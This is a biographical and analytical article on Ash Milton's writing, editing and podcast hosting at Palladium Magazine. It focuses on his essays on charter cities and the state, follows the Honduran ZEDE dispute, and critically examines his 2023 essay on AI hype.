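# Ash Milton: career and writing at Palladium Magazine

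## Milton's roles at Palladium as writer, editor and podcast host

Ash Milton is a writer, podcast host and contributing editor at Palladium, a magazine about how governments and other institutions work and what might replace them. Between September 2018 and November 2023 he published 17 pieces there, most of them essays on politics, history and industry. He was one of three named hosts of the Palladium Podcast, which ran from 2019 to 2023.

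### The magazine

Wolf Tivy and Jonah Bennett founded Palladium in September 2018. Tivy had trained as a mechanical engineer. Bennett had worked for four years as a national security journalist and briefly at a think tank, according to Flux's *Jonah Bennett*. The magazine's publisher is the American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit that depends on reader support and philanthropic grants. Palladium publishes new articles free online each week, and members get a quarterly print edition. It now lists Samo Burja as editor-in-chief and Tivy as editor-at-large. Burja also founded Bismarck Analysis, a political-risk consultancy that helps run the magazine day to day.

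Palladium calls its subject "governance futurism", meaning the future of government and social institutions. Tivy explained the thinking behind it to the podcaster Will Jarvis in a May 2021 interview, *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy*. He had left engineering because he no longer believed that society's biggest problems were engineering problems. One of his examples was nuclear power. Working reactors exist, but society mostly declines to build them, so he doubted that a better reactor would change much. He thought the real bottleneck was that nobody had a good theory of how to run a civilization, and he saw Palladium as a place to work one out.

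By 2021 Tivy had three goals. He wanted people to relearn how to build institutions deliberately, and he wanted the West to rebuild its industry, since he thought the "post-industrial" economy was only an industrial economy in decline. He also wanted humanity to manage the planet's ecosystems actively instead of merely trying to do them less harm. Milton did not necessarily share this program, but much of what he wrote and recorded covers the same subjects.

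Tivy also told Jarvis that he, Bennett and Milton all come from Vancouver, as do many of the magazine's best writers, and that Milton had been working with the founders "pretty much the whole time". These seem to be the only biographical details about Milton that Palladium's circle has offered in public. Tivy described a loose network of ambitious young people who had found each other, partly over the internet, in a city he considered unambitious. Palladium's author page for Milton has no biography, and its show notes mention neither his education nor any work before 2018.

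### The articles

Milton's first piece appeared on 29 September 2018, within the magazine's first month. Palladium's *Ash Milton* page lists everything since: five pieces in 2018, three in 2019, one in 2020, two in 2021, two in 2022 and four in 2023, the last on 24 November. (Each entry also carries a second date, usually in 2026. That date changes by itself and does not mark a revision.)

The five pieces from 2018 came out within three months, and all are about places or movements where liberal political ideas had run into trouble. The first covered the Visegrad countries of Eastern Europe and their dispute with Brussels over the continent's ideological foundations. In the second, Milton argued that charter cities, new cities with their own laws or administration, would not bring the decentralized government their advocates hoped for. The third was about China's Belt and Road Initiative,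 a regional development program that Milton thought outsiders could understand only through Chinese political ideas. In the fourth, Milton found contradictions between liberal theory and the facts of sovereignty and power in the writings of Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister whom many Canadians credit with making their country liberal and multicultural. In the fifth, on Catholic political theology, Milton argued that the long Catholic effort to come to terms with the liberal order was giving way to confrontation, as the Church outside Europe and North America gained influence under Pope Francis.

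In 2019 he turned to economics and territory. In one essay he argued that American workers' anger at globalization would not by itself produce a new political coalition, because the working class was too divided. In another he warned that North America could lose out in the Arctic, and in access to the Northwest Passage shipping route, unless it adopted a bold development plan. The third was a favorable review of economist Mariana Mazzucato's *The Value of Everything*, which he read as a case for rebuilding state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. His only article of 2020, *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization*, returned to the subject of his charter-cities essay.

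After that, Milton's output became slower and more varied. *The Rebirth of Industrial Mastery* (July 2021) argues that fundamental change comes from outside established paradigms, so a society that leaves no room for new founders cannot progress. This is close to Burja's "great founder theory", which holds that talented individuals and small groups build the institutions everyone else lives in. Milton and Tivy had interviewed Burja about the theory a year earlier. In November 2021 Milton and Stephen Pimentel co-wrote an essay on liberal education, arguing that schooling reproduces society's worst neuroses and that institutional reform would not cure this. An August 2022 essay told the life of Henri Grégoire, a country priest who became a leader of the French Revolution. In Milton's view, Grégoire's ideas mattered more to later revolutions than to his own.

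Two of the 17 pieces are interviews. In December 2022 Milton spoke with Martin Rees, the astrophysicist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, about how science can serve society and the obstacles facing young people who want to become scientists. A month later he published a conversation with Simon Mann, a mercenary who had fought in the Angolan civil war, joined a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea and spent time in some of Africa's worst prisons.

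The three remaining essays of 2023 are the most polemical. *The Triumph of the Good Samaritan* attacked people who use the language of compassion to excuse parasitic behavior, and contrasted them with a notion of charity as enforcing "a superior form of life". *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* was about investors' excitement over deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. *You Won't Survive As Human Capital* was about families, alliances and the impersonal organizations that now regulate people's lives. These essays are more concerned with how people should live and whom they should trust than the 2018 pieces, which are mostly about states and blocs.

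### Contributing editor and managing editor

Palladium's article pages list Milton as a contributing editor, which at many magazines means a regular contributor rather than someone who runs the publication. The title appears undated under his articles from 2018 and 2020 as well as the later ones, so readers can't tell from it when he got the title. The website most likely prints each author's latest title under all their articles.

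Dated sources describe his job differently. In April 2020, Palladium introduced a podcast episode as a conversation among "Palladium editors" Tivy, Milton and Matt Ellison. In May 2021, Tivy told Jarvis that the editorial team now consisted of himself and Milton. In September 2022, when Milton discussed his Grégoire essay on the podcast, Palladium called him its managing editor in its newsletter. That title normally belongs to the person who keeps a publication running from week to week.

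So for part of this period Milton was much more central to the magazine than the title "contributing editor" suggests. He was probably managing editor first and contributing editor afterwards, though no dated announcement of a change has been found, and it is uncertain whether he is still a contributing editor. He does not appear to have been editor-in-chief. Bennett held that post at one time, Tivy held it by May 2021, and Burja holds it now.

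His work as an editor may also explain why he published only one article in 2020 and two in 2021. In those years the podcast was busiest and, according to Tivy, the editorial team shrank to two people.

### The podcast and the digital salons

The podcast is the larger body of work, at least by volume. Palladium lists 102 episodes on its feed and names Bennett, Tivy and Milton as the hosts. Play Podcasts' *Palladium Podcast* lists a total of roughly 130 hours, with 46 episodes in 2020. Milton takes part in more than fifty episodes. Palladium's published summaries give the questions more often than the answers and seldom separate Milton's view from Tivy's, so they are limited evidence of what he thinks.

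Milton was on the podcast by 11 March 2019, when, according to Palladium, the hosts talked with Miguel Morel about his reporting from Venezuela and about the team's experiences in Caracas, Bogotá and Buenos Aires. Most of Milton's episodes that year followed the same pattern, with two or three hosts and a writer whose article Palladium had just published. Outside guests included Mark Lutter, who discussed charter cities, and the economist Glen Weyl, who discussed his proposals to redesign property ownership and voting. By January 2020 Milton was also interviewing guests alone. That month he interviewed Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological and economic progress. Crawford told his readers, in The Roots of Progress' *Podcast interview*, that the two had gone deep into political and social philosophy.

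The pandemic led Palladium to add a second format, the "digital salon", an online interview with a small invited audience. Tivy held the first in March 2020, on the response to the coronavirus. Milton joined him for the second, and over the following months they interviewed the economist Robin Hanson on insurance against pandemics, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke on the loss of shared meaning, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum on mechanism design, and Stephen Wolfram on institutions and scientific progress. That autumn, they also interviewed Prince Michael of Liechtenstein about how small states survive.

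Robert Zubrin, the guest at the second salon, is an aerospace engineer and the founder of the Mars Society. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Robert Zubrin* (2020) was about how people could settle Mars. Zubrin is best known for Mars Direct, a mission plan that would use resources already on Mars, mainly to make fuel for the flight home, so that the crew need not carry all the fuel from Earth. His biography on the page puts the cost at an eighth of NASA's previous estimate. That figure is a selling point of the plan rather than an independent assessment, but it shows why he appealed to a magazine with Palladium's concerns. In his view, better planning with existing technology could achieve most of what was needed.

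In June the guest was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had been an investor director of the AI company DeepMind and had helped found two organizations concerned with catastrophic risks. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020) was about the dangers of AI. Tallinn had already told the magazine in 2019 that governments might need to regulate large concentrations of computing power. The podcast had also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, in an interview that Bennett and Tivy conducted without Milton. In the Tallinn salon, Milton took part in a serious conversation about AI risk three years before he wrote about AI himself. There is no record of what he thought of Tallinn's worries at the time.

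In Palladium's *Digital Salon with Bruno Maçães* (2020), Maçães, Portugal's Europe minister from 2013 to 2015, argued that America was ripe for a re-founding while Europe and China were stagnating, and that liberalism had stopped delivering progress. These claims fit together only if America can become something other than the liberal society it has been, and the salon's title, which refers to a "new America", suggests that it can. In May, Milton had discussed some of the same topics one-on-one with Samuel Hammond, then director of poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. According to Palladium, they asked whether optimism about technology was justified, whether the San Francisco Bay Area could remake American politics, and whether China's leaders think more like Confucius or like Marx.

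From October 2020 Tivy and Milton recorded more conversations without a guest. The episodes drew on discussions in the magazine's members' community, and Palladium later kept the second half of many of them for paying members. The titles were often more provocative than the subjects. Palladium (2020) describes the hosts' target in *It's Time to Kill Science* as the "scientific mythos", the story that gives science its public authority. They thought this story had collapsed, and they looked for something else that could legitimize knowledge and government that relies on it, going back to ancient Greece for part of the answer. An episode four days earlier had treated objectivity and neutrality as failed ideals and asked how truth and meaning could survive without them. Neither episode was an attack on research itself, and two years later Milton asked Martin Rees how science could serve society,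 quite respectfully as far as the published description shows.

Other conversations between the two took up Tivy's themes. In *The First Planet We're Terraforming Is Earth* (Palladium, 2021), they rejected both of the usual environmental programs, arguing that neither small adjustments to the energy supply nor "degrowth", a deliberate shrinking of the economy along with a return to nature, would be enough. They argued that people were already reshaping the planet irreversibly and should decide what they wanted it to become. The hosts admitted that this left an ethical problem open, since respect for the rest of the living world is hard to reconcile with a license to remake it. Other episodes covered the idea of progress, the role of cults in starting civilizations, and elites and industrial development.

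China came up more than any other foreign country, and the episode summaries show something like an argument about it developing over time. The fullest version is in the summary of the August 2021 episode *Chinese High Modernity* (Palladium, 2021). The hosts said that America had been the core of industrial civilization since the early twentieth century, and that China was now the most powerful of the rising countries at its edge. But China was already approaching a stagnating population and an uncertain political succession, and they wondered whether its rebirth contained the start of a new decline. They also noted that Westerners who discuss China are often really discussing the West.

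Three months later, Tivy and Milton turned from the rivalry between China and the West to their similarities. In *The Digital State and its Psyche* (Palladium, 2021), they explained why scientific management by digital means was becoming a dominant philosophy of government in both, and why governments no longer wanted to mobilize their populations. An episode in between, on centralized societies, had discussed the psychological strain of living where everything is tracked. The hosts were unsure whether the problem was too much scale or too little social complexity (Palladium, 2021). In April 2022 Milton discussed the comparison between China and the West with Dylan Levi King, a translator and writer in Tokyo. According to Palladium's summary, King said that local Communist Party officials had tried economic reforms in the 1960s and 1970s that laid the groundwork for China's later success,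 but that the country had since become as prone as the West to financialization and government by opinion poll. He still saw room for experiment on China's frontiers.

By then Milton was mostly hosting alone, and many episodes accompanied articles in the print edition, which had started around the end of 2020. He recorded one in Brazil with Avetis Muradyan on why elites so often rise out of the criminal underworld. In another, he spoke to Fin DePencier, the magazine's correspondent in Kharkiv, in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022, Nicolas Villarreal described to him how Amazon and Walmart manage their supplies with feedback systems much like the one socialist Chile had built to plan its economy. Such systems deal with the "bullwhip" problem, in which producers far up a supply chain learn too late that demand has changed. Villarreal complained that they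 also force workers to keep pace with the machine, to the point of exhaustion and injury.

Milton's last episode, a conversation about how Finland's Green Party came to support nuclear energy, came out on 30 November 2022. The podcast released nothing more until September 2023, when Tivy and Ellison recorded a short bonus episode to promote a month-long AI gathering in Spain. It has released nothing since. Milton went on writing for another year. His known appearances as a guest are all on Palladium's own podcast, where colleagues interviewed him about the Mazzucato review, the decentralization essay and Grégoire.

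## Essays on charter cities, decentralization and the state

Milton set out his view of the state mainly in two essays, from October 2018 and April 2020. Both are about decentralization, meaning the transfer of decisions from a central government to cities, regions or private groups. He argues that decentralization works when a strong central government carries it out for its own purposes, and that people who hope to use it to escape government will be disappointed.

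### Why charter cities would strengthen the state

The economist Paul Romer made charter cities famous in a 2009 TED talk. Many poor countries lack institutions that investors trust, and reforming a whole country at once is very hard. Romer proposed starting with better rules in one small territory, perhaps with foreign help, and extending them if they worked. The closest precedent was the special economic zone, an area where a state applies different economic rules than it does in the rest of the country. China used such zones, especially Shenzhen, to try out markets.

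Many supporters of charter cities were libertarians who hoped that new cities would bypass slow national governments. Milton (2018) pointed out in *Why Charter Cities Won’t Lead to Decentralized Government* that their favorite examples did not fit this hope. The Chinese Communist Party used Shenzhen and Hong Kong to test reforms, and Dubai belongs to a federation of Islamic monarchies. A single established government backed each city and could guarantee the rules and collect the benefits. Milton suspected that the cities had worked because of this backing, which advocates treated as a historical accident that later projects could do without.

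He used Honduras as a contrast. Its government had created a constitutional framework for "employment and economic development zones", or ZEDEs, in which a Honduran administrator would answer to an independent commission and foreign jurisdictions could have a role in the courts. By 2018 many parts of the plan had stalled. Romer had withdrawn because the transparency committee he was to chair never met. Mark Klugmann, a member of the original commission, had told the BBC that the delay would be inexplicable if Honduran decision-makers were united.

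Building on Klugmann's remark, Milton argued that nearly every reform meets opposition, yet some governments go ahead anyway. If Honduran leaders sincerely wanted the zones and still couldn't build them, either they did not control parts of their own government or they feared losing power to rivals. He argued that a secure government has less to fear from either problem. It can wait for a risky project to succeed and offer the people affected a better bargain.

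He then divided the work of building such a city into three roles. The first is providing the territory, which only a state can do. The second is supplying the laws and the officials to apply them, part of which a company could in theory do. The third is investing, which comes last because investors need to trust whoever fills the first two roles. In Shenzhen, China provided both the land and the laws itself, while in Hong Kong and Macau it inherited the legal framework from another state. Milton doubted that the Party would have gone ahead so readily if foreign powers alone had supplied the institutions.

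He allowed one major exception for the zones that Chinese investors were building in African countries with weak governments, including a walled-off zone near Lagos with plans for its own harbor, power grid and police force. Milton argued that the Chinese state supplied the security that the host could not. This preserves his rule but makes it less strict, because if any strong state in the background is enough, the theory could explain almost any project afterwards. He also compared these zones to Western colonies, which secure imperial powers had sometimes developed as long-term assets, and he complained that accusations of neocolonialism kept Western governments from planning as comprehensively as China did.

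Milton concluded that governments would build charter cities only where they expected the cities to strengthen them. His main example of a future project was NEOM, a planned Saudi industrial zone of 26,500 square kilometers with a budget of $500 billion. Milton thought that Crown Prince Mohammad bin Salman, who had removed his rivals, now felt safe enough for controlled reform. If NEOM succeeded, he argued, it would give the Saudi leadership economic growth, more legitimacy and a place to test new policies without disturbing the rest of the country.

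Milton thought charter cities could spare hundreds of millions of people displacement and poverty, but he rejected the ideology around them. He called it a liability for Western advocates who had to compete with pragmatic Chinese and Middle Eastern builders. Palladium later reprinted the essay in two print editions.

### Center and periphery

In *Mariana Mazzucato Has Reinvigorated the Most Important Battle in Economics* (2019), a review of Mazzucato's *The Value of Everything*, Milton found an explanation for why rich countries seem to have lost some of their state capacity. Economists once argued about which activities create wealth and which merely capture it. In Mazzucato's account, most dropped the question when they began to treat value as whatever buyers are willing to pay. Finance then came to look highly productive, and governments came to believe that they could create little value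 themselves.

Milton took from the book the idea that government decline reinforces itself. When a government cuts or contracts out work it used to do well, it loses expertise, and its poorer results become an argument for contracting out more. One of Mazzucato's examples is the British security firm G4S, which was fined for at least 100 breaches of its prison contracts between 2010 and 2016 but kept winning contracts because few firms have the specialized knowledge to compete. The review mostly relays her evidence without testing it. Bennett and Tivy discussed it with Milton for 83 minutes in Palladium's *The Battleground of Economic Value* (2019). Their topics included whether finance is productive at all and how hard it is to police rent-seeking, the pursuit of income from controlling something instead of producing it.

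Five months later, Milton published *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization*, which generalized the argument about cities and reused several of the book's examples of publicly funded technology, including GPS, the internet and Google's algorithm. He called the power that coordinates a country the "center" and the local governments, firms and groups around it the "periphery". Milton thought that in a well-governed country the two strengthen each other in a feedback loop, whereas Americans tend to assume that one can gain only at the other's expense.

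The loop works because central government and local groups are good at different things. A central government can act at scale and overrule local interests when they conflict with the common good. But it often lacks the knowledge spread among local people, and it tends to keep applying a solution after conditions have changed. Local groups have that knowledge. They can experiment and copy each other's successes, and when one fails the others carry on, but they can't easily coordinate. Milton's historical model was the "American System" of the nineteenth century, in which tariffs and federal spending on transport developed the industrial east and the frontier together.

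Writing in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Milton used China and Taiwan as two ends of a spectrum. China's response was centralized. The government suppressed information it considered destabilizing, but could then act on an enormous scale. Taiwan's government let information flow and relied much more on its citizens, which helped it respond early. It had prepared for this over several years through Audrey Tang, a programmer who became digital minister and worked closely with g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a community of volunteers who build open-source tools for government.

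Taiwan's app for finding face masks is an example of this loop. In a shortage, buyers cannot tell which places still have masks. A ministry could collect that information, but it might take months to commission the software. In Taiwan, g0v programmers worked with Tang on apps that tracked the mask supply in real time. According to Milton, this reduced shortages and let masks go where people needed them. The programmers worked quickly and were willing to experiment, and the government provided official support and the means to spread a tool that worked. Milton saw this as the general pattern in Taiwan, where citizens start something without waiting for approval and officials then scale up whatever succeeds.

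Milton gave no figures for the drop in shortages, and the app was only one of many measures. Taiwan's government also linked its health insurance records to customs and immigration data, and tracked people in quarantine by their phones. The example shows how cooperation between center and periphery can work, but not how much it contributed to Taiwan's success. Milton warned that the United States could not simply copy a highly educated, homogeneous island. He also called the Chinese Communist Party's fear of its own population a failure.

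He proposed a "barbell model" for America, with strong institutions at the national and local levels and less in between. The federal government would work directly with cities, states and firms that had shown they could get things done, regardless of their formal rank. If Los Angeles and Utah could organize similar numbers of people, for instance, it would treat them as equals. Later it might let interested cities become something like special economic zones, and allow more local experiments with housing, land use and voting. Some state governments and outdated federal agencies would lose influence.

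Milton took the idea of going around the middle from China, whose central government often bypasses slow or corrupt mid-level officials. But American states have constitutional powers of their own, and Milton did not explain how Washington could get around a state that objected. Nor did he explain who would judge which partners were competent, or what would stop a president from favoring political allies. He warned that if the center stayed ineffective, successful regions would eventually ask why they should keep sending it resources.

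### The case for charter cities

Mark Lutter, one of the advocates Milton had written about, came on the podcast in June 2019. He had founded the Center for Innovative Governance Research, which promotes charter cities. Palladium's notes for the episode, *Mark Lutter on Charter Cities*, describe its subject but include none of Lutter's answers. He had made his case at length that March in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Mark Lutter on trying to end poverty by founding well-governed ‘charter’ cities* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

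Lutter agreed with Milton on much. He considered state capacity very important, and gave the example of a bus from Honduras to El Salvador that left only at six in the morning because bandits controlled part of the road after dark. He had given up the idea of having a foreign government run the city because he thought it politically impossible. He was also deliberately moving away from the libertarian tradition of founding new countries. Milton's criticism therefore applies better to the wider libertarian enthusiasm for charter cities than to Lutter's version.

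Milton and Lutter differed over why Shenzhen succeeded. Lutter said that many of its reforms began with local officials and Hong Kong businessmen, who proposed them to Beijing. He also observed that China had a capable state for much of its history without growing rich, and that growth came when the rules changed. Milton could accept the point about local initiative, and he more or less does in his 2020 essay, where the Party's role is to make room for experiments and decide which to adopt. The point about timing is harder for him, because a capable state that existed before the boom cannot by itself explain it.

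Lutter also thought that a weak state could rely on someone else's capacity. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, he said, a Firestone rubber plantation with about 10,000 people had a few cases and no deaths, because its managers looked up the standard advice and enforced quarantine. He thought a charter city could do the same for government in general. This is a single anecdote about a company with firm control over a small area, but it shows that an organization other than a state can supply order.

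Lutter looked to build charter cities in countries that were neither the best nor the worst governed, with incomes of roughly $1,000 to $5,000 a head. Well-governed countries hardly need them. An adviser to Rwanda's government had told him, in effect, that if the government heard of a good policy, it would simply pass it. The worst-governed countries can't be trusted to keep their promises. Lutter admitted that the right balance was hard to find. If Milton is right that only secure and capable states can make such cities work, the countries that could build them are mostly those that would gain least from them.

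### Honduras after 2018

Honduras eventually got its zones. The best known, Próspera, is on the island of Roatán and is promoted by an American company. According to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024), a small number of zones received 50-year concessions. So the leaders whom Milton had thought too insecure to move forward did start the project, but they could not make it last beyond their time in power.

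The left-wing president Xiomara Castro wanted to abolish the zones, and in 2022 Congress moved to repeal the law behind them. That December, Próspera's investors filed for arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between investors and states. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the claim at $10.8 billion. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, and in September of that year its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. An earlier court had ruled the other way. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* attributes both rulings to politics, since each court consisted largely of supporters of the party then in power. The new ruling applied even to existing zones, though Próspera had argued beforehand in *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law* that Honduran law protects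 rights people have already acquired.

Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, changed course by signing the ICSID convention in March 2026, and ICSID (2026) announced that it would take effect for Honduras on 16 August. Próspera's case was still open in May, when the tribunal invited outsiders to apply to submit arguments (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 7*, 2026). Próspera is also still doing business, and in July it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). Yet the zones "remain legally void", as Cruz (2026) put it in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

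The Honduran government does not seem to have a single policy on Próspera. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, reports that the economy secretary signed an agreement on 17 July recognizing the zone as an intermediary with foreign investors. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that two months later the state's lawyers filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which responded by asking for talks.

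Milton's diagnosis of a divided elite fits the Honduran case well, though the trouble came at a different stage than he expected. The problem was whether the host country would keep its commitments. Lutter had named this as a common worry about charter cities, since the host may take over a city once it succeeds. His safeguard was treaties that let investors pursue a country's assets abroad. Próspera's investors are now using a treaty to seek compensation, which may give Honduran governments a reason to bargain but has not restored the zone's legal basis.

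These events can also be read as a sign of disagreement between Honduras's main parties rather than of a weak state. Castro's government campaigned against the zones, Congress acted against them and the court struck them down. A state that abolishes something it opposes isn't obviously weak, and a democracy can have a great deal of state capacity without agreement between its main parties.

### What a few successes can prove

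Milton's argument has a selection problem. He started from cities famous for their success and noticed that all had secure governments. To show that security caused the success, he would also need to look at zones that secure governments built but that had little success. If there were many of those, security might be necessary for success but would predict it poorly. He did list other projects under established states, in countries such as Morocco, Oman and South Korea, but many were still plans or building sites, so they showed only that secure governments start cities.

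The record of ordinary zones suggests that Shenzhen is unusual. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday* describes an estimate, based partly on a World Bank study of special economic zones, that charter cities would produce smaller direct benefits than the best charities, even over decades. The estimate left out the possibility that a city could lead a whole country to change, as Shenzhen did. Lutter objected that the study covered only zones of up to about ten square kilometers, far smaller than the cities he had in mind. His objection is fair, but it leaves only a few examples to support the case for large zones, and Milton's theory relies on the same ones.

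It is also unclear how to tell whether a government is secure before seeing how its project turns out. Milton inferred the weakness of the Honduran leadership largely from the delay that this weakness was supposed to explain. In 2018 he presented China's Communist Party as secure enough to take risks with its zones, but in 2020 he wrote that it feels its control is precarious, "for good reason". He might answer that the Party commands its officials firmly while fearing the public. In that case, control over officials is what matters, and it is narrower than security in general and easier to check.

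Milton says that successful cities strengthen the governments that build them, so some of the security in Beijing or Dubai today could be a result of growth as well as a cause of it. A project like NEOM is a better test than either, because he judged its sponsor secure in advance. If a ruler with few rivals and a $500 billion budget cannot make a new city work, then a secure state is not enough.

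The narrower claim in the 2018 essay holds up better against these objections. It says governments are unlikely to keep tolerating a city that weakens them, because they control the territory and can take back the powers they grant. The Honduran case supports this claim, but it gives less support to the barbell model's assumption that a strong center will use its strength to produce good local government.

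## The 2023 essay on AI hype

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Milton published *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* in Palladium. He thought people were judging deep learning tools by an old story in which machines replace humans, when they should have looked at what the tools did. He expected the tools to survive and become ordinary, but he expected believers in the story to misdirect a great deal of money first, perhaps enough to make AI a net loss for the economy.

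### AI as a brand

Milton opened the essay with the story of a friend who had sold his startup and gone to work on AI for a big industry outside tech. The friend had an intern watch footage and label it by hand, and called the result AI. If the stakeholders liked it, he could build the software later. Milton believed that companies all over the world were doing this, and that being "in AI" had as much to do with branding and social circles as with how anyone did the work.

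His main statistic is that up to 40 percent of AI companies in Europe use no machine learning. It goes back to a March 2019 report by the investment firm MMC Ventures, whose analysts reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 countries. Their finding was weaker than Milton's version. Barclays' *New research from MMC Ventures identifies 'the age of the AI entrepreneur'* (2019) says that 40 percent showed "little evidence of AI". According to Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*, MMC tested whether AI was "material to a company's value proposition", so a company that used machine learning for something minor could still fail.

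Many of these companies had not called themselves AI startups either. Outside websites had often given them the label, according to The Quint, though MMC's head of research thought that most of the companies knew about it. They had little reason to object, since the business school HEC Paris reports that the label could bring in 15 to 50 percent more funding. This funding increase supports Milton's point about incentives better than the 40 percent figure does.

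He then explains why the tech industry as a whole gains from the hype. Software companies have an advantage in solving software problems, so if they can convince everyone that all the important problems are software problems, they will get more of society's money and attention. Milton calls this acting as an "epistemic cartel", though he allows that many of those involved sincerely believe what they say. Venture capital funds gain most directly. They encourage young people to found AI startups, buy stakes in the best ones, and profit when later investors pay more.

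Milton used Tesla as his example of what can go wrong. Elon Musk tried to automate too much of its car production, and the robots could not make the small corrections to screws and bolts that human workers made naturally. Tesla had to redesign the factory at great expense. Tivy had given up engineering over similar doubts about technical fixes, so the argument suited Palladium.

"Cartel" is too strong a word for what Milton describes, because cartel members coordinate and these are competitors who each have their own reason to tell the same story. He also says that Washington sees AI as a security question and China's Communist Party sees it as a way to monitor the population, so every center of power seems to describe AI in a way that expands its own role. This is a good reason to check the industry's claims, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

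### The people behind the machines

Milton thought the public judged AI "real" if it could work without people, which gave companies a reason to hide the people their AI relied on. One of his examples was Google Duplex, a service that telephones restaurants and books tables in a human-sounding voice. He wrote that a year after launch, Duplex still needed human help with 40 percent of its calls.

The numbers come from The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Google told the paper that a human started about 25 percent of the calls and stepped in at some point in about 15 percent of the others. Milton gave both figures correctly but then added them. The total is about 36 percent, because the 15 percent applies to only three quarters of the calls. A bigger problem is that the figures were four years old when he used them and described a system that predated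 the language models behind the 2023 excitement.

In the reporters' own test of Duplex, humans made three of the four successful bookings, a larger share than Google's figures suggested. One of the callers, a man with an Irish accent, laughed when a waiter asked if he was a robot. Google said it used people partly out of caution, for example when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations. The company had disclosed in Google Research's launch post, *Google Duplex*, that the system would pass tasks it could not complete to a human operator, but it had left this out of its public demonstration.

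Milton's larger example was Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplied labeled data to clients such as OpenAI and the US military. He wrote that it hired about 240,000 workers through an in-house agency called Remotasks and kept the two brands strictly apart. These details match a Forbes profile from that April, Cai's *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers* (2023). Scale said it separated the brands to protect client confidentiality, but early employees told Cai that the aim was to hide the company's strategy from competitors and avoid scrutiny.

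Cai's account of Scale's finances supports Milton's view that the core of the business was outsourcing. In 2018 Scale paid outside agencies for labelers, and its gross margin fell from about 65 percent to almost 30 percent that year. It then expanded Remotasks, with more than a dozen facilities in Southeast Asia and Africa, and by mid-2019 the margin had risen to 69 percent. Many of the workers earned less than a dollar an hour.

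Milton also gave Scale a "$7.3 billion market cap", which is a mistake because the company was private. The figure is the valuation from a funding round that Fortune (2021) reported that April. Two years later, according to Cai, Scale's shares were trading privately 42 percent below the price of its last round, so investors had already become more cautious than readers would gather from Milton's figure.

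Milton does not distinguish between the ways the two companies depended on people. Duplex's operators handled individual calls, so more calls meant more work for them. Scale's labelers produced training data, and a model trained on that data can be used any number of times without them. The need for operators shows that a machine cannot yet do the job by itself. The need for labelers does not show this, since their work may be what it takes to build a machine that can.

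### Prices and conversations

Milton's economic argument starts from Friedrich Hayek's idea that market prices are signals that combine what many people privately know. Prices do this only if people have different information and act on it. If most investors in AI have heard the same story and believe it, Milton argued, prices mostly reflect the story. Skeptics don't necessarily correct the prices, because an investor who recognizes a bubble can make money by joining it early. Milton cited George Soros, who said he rushes to buy when he sees a bubble forming.

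As evidence, Milton cited the chipmaker Nvidia, which had gained $700 billion in market value in 2023 and traded at almost 20 times its expected revenue. He also pointed to Twitter, where Musk had cut about 80 percent of the staff and the app kept working. Milton concluded that an inflated "tech" valuation had let the company hire five times as many people as it needed.

Neither example shows that the prices were wrong. An app can keep running while the business behind it loses something of value, and Nvidia's price would also have risen if investors had correctly predicted how many chips AI companies would buy. Milton said not to trust rising prices but offered no way to tell a price inflated by hype from one based on a good forecast, so rising prices can't count against his theory.

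He also asked people in four fields what was happening at work. Two were friends in Montreal's film and music scenes. Sarah, who did post-production on films and series, said the middle had "already emptied out" of her industry before AI arrived, and that storyboard timelines had fallen from between three and six months to one month or less. The music producer worried that image generators would end up learning from their own output, and doubted they would make art better.

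An investment manager used ChatGPT "for drudgery" such as transcribing conversations. He thought senior people in finance were safe because their work depended on knowing many people and spotting unusual deals. He expected firms to hire perhaps a quarter as many junior analysts, at twice the pay. He also thought large firms might use AI as an excuse to get rid of weak performers. Two lawyers, Zach and Shannon, used AI tools mainly to edit documents and sort contracts. Zach expected some cuts to support staff, but Shannon had not seen any.

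Milton concluded that people in finance and law judged AI more sensibly than people in tech, because they asked how it could make their best people more valuable. He admitted that their insularity had probably made them miss some of its potential. He interviewed only five people, so the interviews are more illustration than evidence. He also quoted no junior analysts or legal assistants, although his interviewees expected those workers to be affected most.

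### Milton's position on AI risk

Milton argued that people who hope for AGI and people who fear it both assume, without proof, that machines will eventually replace humans. Whether they imagined the result as utopia or extinction was, he wrote, "a matter of taste". He traced the assumption to decades of science fiction and to a common Silicon Valley belief that minds are mechanical, so engineers can build them. The assumption had persisted through several changes of technology, including the failure of Japan's computing program in the 1980s. He did not argue that AGI is impossible.

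Milton put Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to halt AI development, in the same tradition as the enthusiasts. He also included people who called for a "Butlerian jihad", a war against thinking machines like the one in the *Dune* novels. He recommended that small groups work out independent models of society and assess the tools carefully. He is not known to have proposed any regulation of AI or any method of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

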